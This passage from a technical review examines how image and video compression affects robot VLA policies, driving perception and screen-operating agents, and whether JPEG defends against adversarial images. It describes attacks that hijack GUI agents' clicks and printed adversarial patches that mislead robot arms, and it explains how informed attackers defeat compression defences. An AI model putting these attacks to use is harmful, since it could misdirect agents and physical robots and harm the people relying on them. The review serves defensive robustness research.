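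The cause is unclear, but one possibility is the limit of 220 steps per episode. OpenVLA's public evaluation script allows 520 steps for LIBERO-Long, and a policy that ran out of time on that whole suite would lose up to 25 points. But the paper describes the same setup for clean and perturbed episodes. π0.5 also succeeded in 93.0% of episodes when there were five extra objects on the table, which would be unlikely if the time limit made a quarter of the tasks fail.

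The drop in success rate from quality 90 to quality 20 is more informative than the drop from clean images, because whatever lowers the perturbed results presumably affects all three qualities alike. UniVLA loses 45.5 points between quality 90 and quality 20, and π0.5 loses 15. OpenVLA-OFT loses 7, which could be chance. The success rates of TBD-VLA, GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA don't fall. Chen and colleagues' summary score divides perturbed success by clean success, so it includes the suspicious gap between them and makes mild compression look much more harmful than it probably is.

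The slopes may differ because some policies depend more on fine detail, which both JPEG compression and blur remove. The blur column shows that the three policies that get worse as JPEG quality falls are also the three that do badly under moderate blur, and in the same order. UniVLA fits this explanation especially well, since Fei and colleagues also found that blur and fog cut its success rate from 95.2% to 25.3%.

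Fu and colleagues' results for π0.5 are less consistent with this pattern. Their copy of the policy failed under heavy blur, but JPEG compression barely affected it, even at qualities well below 20. The two groups used different versions of the trained model and different software to connect it to the simulator. Because their results disagree, anyone choosing a JPEG quality has good reason to test it on their own system.

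### Video, delay and lost frames

The JPEG tests compress each frame separately. None of these benchmarks reports results for H.264, H.265 or AV1, even though many robots send video over wireless links. The benchmarks therefore don't measure the effects of errors that persist between key frames, small movements that the encoder rounds away, or damage that spreads across the picture after a lost packet.

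The closest substitutes for compression tests are those in which a camera image arrives late or stops changing. *LIBERO-VPro* delayed, froze or replayed the images from one camera while the other stayed up to date. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 97.2% to 20.5% on average. Short interruptions are much less harmful. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* measured a success rate of 86.6% for the same policy under temporary observation faults, compared with 93.3% without them.

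These results matter for choosing JPEG quality, because frames often need heavier compression to arrive on time. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 succeeded 35.0% of the time when each of its movements was delayed by five steps, and 59.5% of the time with JPEG at quality 20. Delaying a movement isn't quite the same as delaying an image, but both make the robot act on old information. On a slow link, a heavily compressed frame that arrives promptly may well be better than a sharp one that arrives late.

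### Combined damage

Chen and colleagues apply one perturbation at a time, as do Fu and colleagues. But an image from a real camera can be slightly out of focus, poorly lit and heavily compressed at once.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested combinations of changes. OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 69.6% under one change to the task and 94.2% under one change to the surroundings. If the two caused failures independently, its success rate under both should have been about 66%, but it was 12.5%. Four other policies scored between 9% and 13% under both changes.

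That uniformity is odd, though. The benchmark has eight test tasks, and 12.5% is one eighth, so perhaps one task remained possible under the combination and the other seven became impossible for any policy. If so, the result shows less than it seems to about how policies handle combined damage.

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing compression together with other problems. They ran the LIBERO-Plus perturbations, which include changes in camera position, lighting and texture, on frames compressed with two learned codecs. The perturbations lowered the success rate, but in most categories compressing the frames to 0.03 to 0.05 bits per pixel with either codec lowered it only slightly more. JPEG normally uses many times that bitrate and produces different artifacts, so it is an open question whether the same holds for JPEG.

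### Real cameras

Simulated frames are unusually easy to compress because they have no sensor noise, their background is perfectly still, and no camera chip has already processed them. An encoder working on real camera footage has to use some of its bits on noise, and the footage may already have been encoded once or twice.

Two of the benchmarks include tests on physical robots, but neither included compression in those tests. *LIBERO-VPro* ran 200 episodes on a Franka arm with missing, contradictory or late camera views. Delaying one camera by a single planning cycle cut π0.5's success rate from 100% to 20% on a pick-and-place task but made no difference on a simpler pushing task. Each condition had only ten trials.

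Fu and colleagues tested a two-armed robot with digital noise and blur, and with oil or a plastic cover on the lens. Worryingly, noise did more harm than blur on the real robot but less in their simulations. In simulation, Gaussian noise at severities 3 and 4 lowered π0.5's score by about 6 points on average, while defocus blur at severities 3 to 5 lowered it by about 70. On the real robot, noise at severities 2 to 4 lowered the score by about 62 points, and blur at severities 3 to 5 lowered it by about 26.

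The tasks, cameras and training data all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. But if the order of noise and blur in simulation can be wrong for a physical robot, JPEG's ranking as one of the milder corruptions may not hold there either.

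## Compression in driving systems and in agents that read screens

Driving research fills some of the gaps in the robot benchmarks because it includes footage from real cameras and tests video codecs as well as JPEG. But most of it measures whether a network detects cars and people in an image, which is only part of driving safely. Agents that operate computers face a different problem because their screenshots are full of small text and thin lines.

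### Why car video needs compression

Carmakers have mostly sent camera images through the vehicle uncompressed, over heavy and expensive dedicated cables. An eight-megapixel camera recording 16 bits per pixel at 30 frames a second produces 3.84 gigabits a second, and a full set of sensors can produce more than 40 gigabits a second. Storage is also a problem. According to *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception* (2024), driving data collections reach exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and developers have to keep them for more than ten years.

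*AdaptAV* (2026) uses cloud computers to keep a car's vision models up to date. It compresses its uploads with H.264 and reports savings of more than 98%. Wang, Chan and Donzella (2022) point out in *Semantic-aware Video Compression for Automotive Cameras* that H.264 and H.265 were mainly optimized for human vision.

### Where detection starts to fail

The usual score for an object detector is *mean average precision* (mAP). It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

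*On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression* (2020) reports that a detector's mAP fell by 22.5% at JPEG quality 15 and by as much as 73.4% at quality 5. The detector found fewer objects, and with lower confidence, but labelled those it found as accurately as before. After retraining on compressed images, its mAP was only 10.8% lower at quality 10.

The same paper gives a fuller curve for a network that locates people's joints. The last column shows how much of the loss, relative to quality 95, retraining eliminated.

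| JPEG quality | Original network, mAP | Retrained network, mAP | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.711 | 0.711 | – |
| 75 | 0.689 | 0.708 | 86% |
| 50 | 0.655 | 0.678 | 41% |
| 15 | 0.413 | 0.654 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.323 | 0.597 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.454 | 58% |

The losses at qualities 75 and 50 are so small that the recoverable percentages mean little. Below quality 50, the recoverable share shrinks as quality falls, as expected if the encoder destroys more of the information. At quality 15, most of the loss still comes from the network's lack of training on compressed images.

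Gandor and Nalepa tested nine ready-made detectors. *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022) summarizes their work as showing that detectors generally tolerate JPEG well, but that their performance declines more clearly than that of image classifiers as quality falls.

A detector running on compressed images could keep a respectable average score while missing the distant pedestrians a fast car needs to detect early. Bhowmik and Barker (2022), in *Lost in Compression*, compressed thermal images at six JPEG qualities from 95 to 5 and ran three detectors on them. Detection worsened more for tiny and small objects than for medium and large ones. On the road, objects often look small because they are far away. If a camera's focal length equals 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 68 pixels high in the image at 25 metres but only 17 at 100 metres,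 about two JPEG blocks.

With video codecs, too, accuracy drops only past a certain level of compression. On KITTI, a collection of real driving footage, the detector Faster R-CNN found vehicles about equally well up to a quantization parameter of 29 or 35, with both H.264 and H.265. Beyond that, its average precision fell by up to about 30%. At 35, the H.264 files were 160 times smaller than the raw video. Retraining on moderately compressed video improved the results at every level of compression, and by about 2% even on uncompressed video. These figures are rough because the labels omit some plainly visible vehicles, so a correct detection can count as a mistake.

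### From detection scores to driving

A planner also needs to know where the road is free. Leppsalu (2025), in *Video Compression Effect on a Camera-based Occupancy Prediction Model*, trained 15 versions of a network that turns images from six cameras into a map of nearby obstacles. The value at each point $x$ of the map is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + d(x)},$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value is 1 at an obstacle, 0.5 one unit away and 0.1 nine units away.

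The versions of the network differed in the codec (Motion JPEG, H.264 or H.265) and its settings. Their maps kept most of the right structures even under heavy compression, but became less stable from one frame to the next. Each version learned from compressed frames, so the experiment mainly tests how much information survives compression. A network trained on clean frames might do worse on compressed ones.

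Leppsalu generated the images in the driving simulator CARLA, partly because two popular datasets of real driving, nuScenes and Waymo's, contain only JPEG images.

All these experiments score predictions on frames that exist in advance, so none of them tests a closed loop. Detection scores are a poor substitute for such a test, partly because they don't depend on when the errors occur. A detector that misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames gets the same score whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is one in ten billion. If a compression error persists from frame to frame, the chance could be as high as 10%. At ten frames a second and 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 14 metres during those ten frames.

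The unstable maps are likewise a sign of possible driving errors. An obstacle that flickers in and out of the map might make a car brake unnecessarily, or the planner might smooth out the flicker, and only a driving test can show which happens.

### What compression does to a screenshot

An agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and takes another screenshot. In *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on real operating systems, the default screenshot is 1920 by 1080 pixels. The agent's software may save the screenshot as a JPEG before sending it to a model on a remote server.

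*Screen Content Image Segmentation Using Robust Regression and Sparse Decomposition* (2016) explains that common codecs handle screen images inefficiently because text and graphics consist of sharp jumps. The edge of the cup in the earlier example needed five DCT coefficients, whereas a vertical line one pixel wide usually needs all eight horizontal frequencies.

Strong compression can erase a pale grey line of brightness 240 that separates two parts of a white page (255). Apart from the average, none of the DCT coefficients in a block containing the line exceeds $\sqrt{2} \times 15 = 21.2$ in magnitude. At quality 10, the smallest relevant quantization step is 50, so these coefficients all round to zero and the block decodes to plain white. At quality 75, the smallest step is 5, and enough coefficients survive to keep the line visible.

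4:2:0 chroma subsampling also degrades small coloured text, because it averages colour over squares wider than a thin stroke. Red text on white stays readable because red is much darker, but text that differs from its background mainly in hue can disappear, like the red wire beside the grey in the earlier example. Many systems tint the edges of black letters to make them look sharper, and subsampling smears these tints.

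Large text generally stays legible after compression, so *TextBoost* (2026), a codec that compresses images into very small files, sends only the small text separately. *3DGS-SC* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructed images of screens, describes text strokes, table borders and thin separators as particularly sensitive to blur. It runs text-recognition software on the images and also scores their edges, because the software can sometimes identify a word even when its letters have deteriorated.

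### Why a single character can matter more than the picture

The standard measure of image quality, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is an average over all pixels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Suppose an encoder changes a 3 into an 8 in an account number by turning 48 pixels from white to black and leaves the rest of a full HD screenshot intact. The PSNR is 46 decibels, which usually counts as nearly flawless, but the agent might send money to the wrong account.

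In *End-to-End Semantic Preservation in Text-Aware Image Compression Systems* (2025), an ordinary learned codec had a higher overall PSNR than one trained to preserve text, but the text in its images was often blurred and software read it less accurately. *Correlating traditional image quality metrics and DNN-based object detection* proposes that measures like PSNR can help predict how well detectors work on compressed car video. That may be reasonable for cars, which cover many pixels, but PSNR is a bad guide to whether digits are still legible.

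Clicking errors also compound, as *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) points out for *grounding*, the task of finding the screen element that an instruction describes. If every click has to be right, an agent that grounds 95% of clicks correctly completes 36% of 20-click tasks. The agent can recover from some errors, such as opening the wrong menu, but it may be unable to reverse others, such as making a payment.

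### Vision-language models on compressed pictures

Most measurements of vision-language models use questions about single images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the images in 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. The table shows the average loss in accuracy, in percentage points, for several of these changes at their strongest level.

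| Change | Qwen3-VL models | InternVL3.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Pixelation | 6.06 | 12.97 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.32 | 26.30 |
| Upsampling | 28.65 | 30.56 |

A loss of 0.31 points amounts to fewer than three questions per model. The questions require the image, since removing it lowered the models' scores by about 47 points on average. Saxena and colleagues suggest that JPEG leaves shapes in place, whereas resampling and distortion disrupt the small patches that these models divide an image into. As in the robot benchmarks, levels of damage are not comparable across types. But anyone who compresses a screenshot has reason to check how their software resizes it too.

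Tasks that depend on small marks are more sensitive to compression. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, asked nine models which of two marked points in a photograph was closer to the camera. Saving the images at quality 70, 80 or 90, or at the default setting, changed the models' ranking considerably. On MME, a more general test, only one pair of models swapped places.

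The ranking exaggerates the effect. Feng and colleagues' accuracies for this task are all multiples of 1/85, and in their default results only two correct answers separate second place from sixth. A few changed answers can therefore reorder the models without any of them getting much worse. Still, answers did change at quality settings where people see no difference. This could matter for screen agents, some of which receive screenshots with numbered boxes drawn around the buttons.

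*Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on heavy compression, with tests of nine models and 11 codecs. The JPEG qualities tested were 1, 3, 5 and 6, far too low for ordinary screenshots, but the results show how differently compression affects text and scenes. The table gives scores for Qwen-Chat-7B, an older model, on reading text and describing photographs, with file sizes in bits per pixel (bpp).

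| Codec | Reading text (out of 1,000) | Describing photographs |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 6 | 311 at 0.62 bpp | 83.1 at 0.27 bpp |
| ELIC, a learned codec | 416 at 0.16 bpp | 93.0 at 0.16 bpp |
| MS-ILLM, a generative codec | 289 at 0.15 bpp | 96.7 at 0.17 bpp |

MS-ILLM did best on photographs and worst on text, as expected of a decoder that synthesizes realistic detail. Larger models were not consistently more robust to compression than smaller ones.

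Zhang and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-VL on compressed images, which separated the effect of lost information from the effect of the model's unfamiliarity with compression. The questions in SEED-Bench cover details such as colours, positions and counts, while those in POPE are about whether a named object is present.

| Test | Uncompressed | JPEG | JPEG after retraining | Share of loss recovered |
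|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 73.8 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 28% |
| POPE | 86.2 | 49.9 | 79.4 | 81% |

The heavily compressed images still showed which objects were present but had lost much of the finer detail. Better retraining might recover more, so these shares are minimums. If the pattern carries over to screens, training would help an agent recognize a blurred window more than it would help it read a blurred digit.

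Another benchmark, R-Bench, covers multiple-choice questions, open questions and captions at three strengths of damage. *Robust-U1* (2026) reports R-Bench scores by task and strength, so they do not isolate the effect of compression.

### Finding the right button

Direct tests of screen-operating agents under JPEG compression are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from tests of grounding on single screenshots, which do not show how often whole tasks would fail.

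Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, counted a prediction as correct if it fell inside the right element's box. They tested noise, blur and changes in colour and contrast, but not JPEG. The largest average drop was about 5%, for the model OS-Atlas under blur. Reducing the resolution did far more harm. These are the success rates at high resolution and with a limit of about 200,000 pixels, a tenth of a full HD screen:

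| Target | UGround | OS-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Text on phones | 96.2 → 94.5% | 94.1 → 72.4% |
| Text on desktops | 94.9 → 85.1% | 92.8 → 48.5% |
| Icons on desktops | 75.7 → 55.0% | 66.4 → 26.4% |
| Text on web pages | 91.9 → 65.8% | 89.3 → 43.2% |

Phones have simpler screens with larger elements, which probably explains why UGround lost so little there. JPEG keeps the number of pixels and removes faint detail, so these losses don't estimate JPEG's effect. They do suggest that, for a fixed file size, an agent may do better with a large screenshot at moderate JPEG quality than with a small one without artifacts.

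Other benchmarks use interactive tasks, where testing JPEG compression would be more informative. *AgentHijack* (2026) adds disturbances such as pop-up windows and resolution changes to OSWorld tasks, and *RealGUINoise* (2026) includes heavy text shadows and cramped lines.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the same models, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. At high resolution, this cut UGround's success rate by 41% and OS-Atlas's by 59%, far more than ordinary noise did. It was harder to make a model click a chosen spot, which covered 0.04% of the image, or about 29 by 29 pixels on a full HD screen. That attack succeeded in 9.9% of cases against UGround and 0.4% against OS-Atlas. At the lower resolution, those rates rose to 23.3% and 3.7%. Shrinking screenshots to save bandwidth can therefore make an agent less accurate and easier to hijack.

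## Compression as a defence against adversarial noise

Shrinking a screenshot made the attacks on UGround and OS-Atlas more effective, but much earlier research aimed to stop attacks by degrading the image. JPEG compression discards faint detail, and adversarial perturbations usually consist of such detail, so compressing every image before the network receives it might remove the attack with little computation. This often works against attackers who ignore the compression but mostly fails against those who plan for it.

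### What rounding does to a perturbation

Suppose a DCT coefficient has a quantization step of 40 and an attacker adds 6 to it. If the coefficient was 5, it becomes 11. Both values round to 0, so the attacker's change disappears. If the coefficient was 17, it becomes 23, which rounds to 40 instead of 0. The decoded coefficient then changes by 40, nearly seven times as much as the attacker added.

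If coefficients were equally likely to fall anywhere between two multiples of the step, the change would cross a rounding boundary with probability 6/40, or 15%. The average change after rounding would be

$$0.15 \times 40 = 6,$$

exactly what the attacker put in. Over thousands of coefficients, rounding would make the perturbation more uneven but no weaker on average.

The defence therefore depends on coefficients clustering near zero, as they do at high frequencies in most pictures. Any coefficient between −14 and 14 still rounds to zero after a change of 6 in either direction. Low-frequency coefficients are more spread out and usually have smaller steps, so changes to them tend to survive. Attacks on ImageNet classifiers often work best at low frequencies, where this defence is weakest. An attacker who knows the quantization table can also look for coefficients close to a rounding boundary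 and push them over it.

### JPEG preprocessing from 2016 to 2018

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, had a further reason to expect JPEG compression to help. Nearly all image collections consist of JPEG files, so a perturbation probably produces an image that no JPEG file would contain, and compressing it again might undo that. They attacked ImageNet photographs with the fast gradient sign method and compressed the results at quality 75. Their classifier, OverFeat, labelled 58% of the original photographs correctly.

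| Change to each pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 23% | 48% |
| 5 levels | 11% | 26% |
| 10 levels | 9% | 17% |

The quantization steps roughly explain this pattern. The DCT preserves the sum of squared values, so changing every pixel of a greyscale block by one level changes a typical coefficient by about one. At quality 75, half a step ranges from 2.5 to about 30, so rounding removes many changes of that size. Coefficient changes of 10 exceed half a step at many low frequencies.

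Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would give the same benefit as JPEG. They took the pixel changes that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled them to random positions and added them to the attacked image. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the benefit depends on where JPEG makes its changes and in which direction.

*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the wavelet-based JPEG 2000 protected a classifier better than JPEG did, especially at high compression. It attributes the protection mainly to both formats suppressing high frequencies. If so, neither format should help much against a low-frequency attack.

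Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG at quality 75 with four other transformations. The most successful were quilting, which rebuilds the picture from a library of a million clean patches, and a method that keeps a random half of the pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible. They also retrained the classifier on transformed images. Their best defence stopped 90% of attacks computed on a different network and 60% of attacks computed on the defended network by someone unaware of the transformation. JPEG was weak against the second kind of attack. They concluded that a good transformation should be random as well as hard to differentiate, and ordinary JPEG is not random.

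*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) compresses each 8-by-8 block at a quality picked at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four classifiers, each retrained at one of these qualities, then vote on the label. Das and colleagues reported that their approaches eliminated up to 94% of attacks by someone without access to the network and up to 98% by someone with partial access. But none of these attackers took the compression into account.

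### Attackers who plan for the compression

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in a coefficient normally leaves the rounded value the same. At the boundaries between rounded values, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such gradients *shattered*, and calls gradients *stochastic* when a random transformation changes them from one attempt to the next. In both cases, the attacker no longer has a reliable direction in which to change the image.

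Hiding the gradient does not remove the harmful perturbations, however. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes this in explaining a warning by Athalye and colleagues. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on hiding the gradient, and they developed ways around each form of hiding. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when working out which way to change the image, and average over the random choices a defence might make. A gradient may be hidden if perturbations computed on another network fool the defended network while direct attacks on it fail.

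Several of SHIELD's developers helped test it against an attacker with full knowledge of its networks and compression. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs in this way. SHIELD labelled only 17 correctly. It gave 643 the label the attacker wanted, even though this was always the one the networks considered least likely. Training the four networks separately, instead of from a common starting point, lowered the 643 to 489.

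The attacker's knowledge explains only part of the collapse, because Cornelius and colleagues also let each pixel value change by up to 16 levels, twice the largest limit in the original fast-gradient tests. Even so, a result of 17 in 1,000 is hard to interpret favourably. Keeping the compression settings secret would be a fragile defence for a robot, since most software uses published defaults and an attacker has only a few plausible settings to try.

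### Quantized observations in reinforcement learning

Rounding can also be applied directly to an agent's observations, without a DCT. In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained Atari agents on frames in which each pixel could take only four values. The method learns these values separately for every pixel position and replaces each incoming value with the nearest of the four. For comparison, they tested bit-depth reduction, which spaces the values evenly.

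The attacks took ten gradient steps per frame. The weaker attack could change each pixel by 3 levels in Freeway and 5 in Pong, and the stronger one by 5 levels in Freeway and 10 in Pong.

| Game and agent | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, ordinary | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, evenly spaced values | 33.2 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| Freeway, learned values | 33.5 | 32.9 | 28.1 |
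| Freeway, RADIAL | 33.4 | 33.4 | 28.5 |
| Freeway, RADIAL with learned values | 33.9 | 33.2 | 32.4 |
| Pong, evenly spaced values | 20.9 | 14.7 | −21.0 |
| Pong, learned values | 21.0 | 20.4 | −20.3 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.8 |
| Pong, RADIAL with learned values | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

(The table omits the ordinary Pong agent. Its published score without an attack is −21, the worst possible, which is almost certainly a misprint.)

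Quantization protected these agents about as well as RADIAL's adversarial training, and combining the two worked better than either alone under the stronger attacks. The evidence that learned values beat evenly spaced ones is thin. Their scores differ by 0.3 points or less under attack in Freeway, and the 14.7 in Pong has a standard error of 5.5. Atari games also suit this defence unusually well. They use a few flat colours, so limiting each pixel to four values probably loses little that matters. A camera image of a cluttered kitchen would lose much more. Luu and colleagues don't specify whether the Atari attack accounted for the quantization, and SHIELD failed when the attack accounted for its defence.

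Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024) did test informed attackers in a companion paper, *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, but not on images. They used five simulated control tasks in which the agent observes 4 to 111 numbers that describe its state. Their main method, *vector quantization*, replaces the whole list of numbers with the nearest of 100,000 to 500,000 typical lists. They compared it with rounding each number separately and with neural networks trained to remove the perturbation.

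The table shows total rewards for two simulated walking robots. The attacker is another agent, trained with reinforcement learning to mislead the agent controlling the robot.

| Task and defence | No attack | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, none | 6,859 | −962 | −962 |
| Ant, separate rounding | 6,543 | 899 | 719 |
| Ant, vector quantization | 4,785 | 4,569 | 4,103 |
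| Ant, denoising network | 5,957 | 1,646 | −150 |
| Walker2d, none | 6,242 | 1,782 | 1,782 |
| Walker2d, separate rounding | 6,266 | 5,968 | 4,019 |
| Walker2d, vector quantization | 5,455 | 5,211 | 5,193 |
| Walker2d, denoising network | 6,184 | 3,240 | 3,143 |

The denoising network lost most of its benefit on Ant once the attacker could compute gradients through it. Vector quantization held up well on both tasks, but it is unclear how much of this is real robustness. An attacker needs a substitute gradient for the quantizer, and might find more harmful perturbations with a better substitute.

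The paper supports its approach with a bound on the value that an attacker can take from the agent. For a policy $\pi$, a transformation $T$ and the best possible attacker $\Psi$,

$$\max_s \big\{V^{\pi\circ T}(s) - V^{\pi\circ T\circ\Psi}(s)\big\} \le \zeta \max_s \max_{\tilde s\in B(s)} \|T(s)-T(\tilde s)\|_2.$$

$V$ is the expected future reward, $B(s)$ contains the permitted alterations of state $s$, and $\zeta$ is a constant. The loss is small if the true and altered states remain close after the transformation. But the bound covers the worst state, which for a quantizer is one next to a rounding boundary, where a small alteration causes a jump of a full step. Coarser steps therefore weaken this guarantee, although they made the agents more robust in practice. The experiments support the defence better than the theorem does, presumably because most states an agent visits aren't close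 to a boundary.

Vector quantization also roughly doubled training time on Ant, and Luu and colleagues consider it too costly for images in its present form.

### A robot attack that survives JPEG

Han, Yao and colleagues published the most direct test on robot policies, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, in August 2026. They used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make natural-looking patches that mislead a VLA when they appear in its camera view. They tested OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, on the LIBERO tasks and counted an attack as successful if the robot failed its task.

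With JPEG compression at quality 10, the patch attack still succeeded in 90% of episodes on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST. With bit-depth reduction or added Gaussian noise, it succeeded in 98–100%. Without any patch, the two policies failed in 23% and 14% of episodes.

The figure for OpenVLA is hard to interpret because those last two rates come from uncompressed images. In Fu and colleagues' tests, JPEG at a quality of about 7 made OpenVLA fail in 72% of episodes without an attack. Many of the failures at quality 10 may therefore come from the compression. The π0-FAST result is harder to explain this way. Han and colleagues also measured how often the robot made the movement the attacker wanted. No defence changed this share much for π0-FAST. It fell most for OpenVLA at the strongest JPEG setting and the coarsest bit depth.

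JPEG's failure here makes sense because the patch is a visible object, not a faint pattern spread over the frame. Its shapes produce large coefficients that survive rounding, as the outlines of bowls and drawers do, so a codec that removed everything of this kind would also remove the objects the robot has to handle. A printed patch also worked on a real Franka arm, so the pattern can survive being printed and captured by a camera.

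### Which step removes an optimized pattern

Because JPEG includes several operations, a successful defence doesn't show which one was responsible. The operations' effects can be separated using the images that Chudoba and colleagues optimized to help multimodal models answer text questions. At quality 95, chroma subsampling caused nearly all the damage. The table adds the results at quality 75, as percentage-point changes in average accuracy.

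| Treatment of the image | Qwen3.5-0.8B | LFM2-VL-1.6B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 75, no subsampling | +0.4 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| 4:2:0 subsampling only | −4.3 | −4.5 | −33.9 |
| Quality 75 with 4:2:0 | −15.2 | −7.4 | −34.3 |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging again | −23.9 | −21.3 | −38.3 |

The intact images had raised the three models' accuracy by about 13, 28 and 38 points over text alone, so default JPEG at quality 75 removed the whole benefit for the first model and most of it for the third. But quantization, the step that is supposed to remove attacks, had almost no effect on its own.

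The strength of the patterns probably explains this. Chudoba and colleagues found that three quarters of the pixel values had moved by more than 8 levels, the usual limit for an attack. Quantization removes only weak patterns, whereas averaging neighbouring pixels removes fine patterns however strong they are. Resizing averages brightness as well as colour, which would explain why it did more damage than subsampling. For the first model, quantization and subsampling together did far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps subsampling weakened the colour patterns enough for the coarse chroma quantization to erase what was left.

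A pipeline with 4:2:0 colour subsampling may stop an attack that relies on fine colour patterns, even at a high JPEG quality. An attacker could easily avoid this protection by changing brightness instead, or by optimizing an image whose colour is already subsampled. Tests of JPEG as a defence should be run with and without subsampling, because otherwise its effect may be mistaken for that of quantization.

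### The cost to clean performance

This kind of defence alters every frame, including the great majority that nobody has attacked. Guo and colleagues retrained classifiers on transformed images, and with the three best transformations the classifiers scored between 65% and 70% on clean photographs, compared with 76% for the ordinary network. Das and colleagues found that stronger JPEG compression generally recovered more accuracy under attack but lost some on clean images. For robots, the loss in performance depends heavily on the policy and the task. π0.5 lost under two points on LIBERO even at very low JPEG quality, while VLA-Adapter lost most of its score on CALVIN.

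Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Let $C$ be the reward a defence costs in a normal episode and $G$ the reward it saves in an attacked one. The defence raises the average reward only if the share of attacked episodes exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+G}.$$

For vector quantization on Ant, $C$ is 2,074 and $G$, against the informed attacker, is 5,065, so attacks would have to occur in more than 29% of episodes to justify the defence. On Walker2d the threshold is 19%. For the quantized Freeway agent under the stronger attack, it is about 1%, because the defence barely reduced performance when there was no attack. If a single attack could cause an injury, a defence would be justified at much lower attack rates.

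No comparable calculation is possible for JPEG on a robot policy, because Han and colleagues did not report how often policies given compressed images succeed without a patch. A robot that already compresses its images to save bandwidth gets whatever protection that gives without further loss of image quality. Lowering the quality further for security is harder to justify, since the loss on ordinary frames is certain and an informed attacker can probably work around the defence.

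## Training and adapting policies to withstand compression

Robots on slow links must use compressed images whether or not compression stops an attacker. A designer can train the policy on such images, build a filter into its network, adjust the policy while it runs, or repair each frame before the policy receives it. Researchers have developed all four kinds of method for visual disturbances in general but have rarely tested them on JPEG. The one robot study below that did so found that its method helped much less with JPEG than with the average disturbance on LIBERO. On CALVIN, however, it helped much more with JPEG than with the average disturbance when the damage was heaviest.

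### Compressing the training images

The most direct method is to compress the training images at random qualities. For each image $x$ with recorded action $a$, the training software picks a quality $q$, compresses and decodes the image, and trains the policy to choose the same action:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(J_q(x)),\,a)\big]$$

Here, $J_q$ is compression and decoding at quality $q$, and $\ell$ is the training loss. Compressing and decoding each training image takes a few milliseconds at most and adds nothing to the robot's reaction time. Retraining on compressed images restored more than half of the performance that the human pose-estimation network had lost at low qualities, which is the best evidence that this method should work.

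Compression during training should match the robot's own pipeline. If the robot compresses frames before shrinking them, the training software should do the same, or the blocks will be the wrong size. It also makes sense to vary the chroma subsampling and to use the same quality for all the frames the policy receives together, as a real encoder usually would. Training on JPEG-compressed frames still leaves out the errors that persist or move across frames in H.264 and H.265 video.

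Training on images compressed at very low quality can give the policy conflicting examples. If two bottles belong on different shelves but look identical once JPEG erases their striped labels, the same image appears in the training data with two different recorded actions. With a squared-error loss, the policy learns to aim between the shelves. Mixing in clean frames preserves the policy's performance on clean images, but the compressed images still don't show which shelf is correct.

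Robot developers already use similar augmentation for other disturbances. *GenPA* (2026) alters each training sample with probability 0.65, adding noise, colour changes or both to each camera image before applying geometric changes. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robot contest, argues that the field underuses such low-compute augmentations and focuses instead on compute-heavy neural ones.

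*La-JEPA* (2026) reports that success under LIBERO-Plus "sensor noise" rose from 67.1% to 81.4% with image augmentation. The augmented policy also trained for longer, so augmentation may not account for the whole gain. The benchmark's sensor noise doesn't include JPEG compression.

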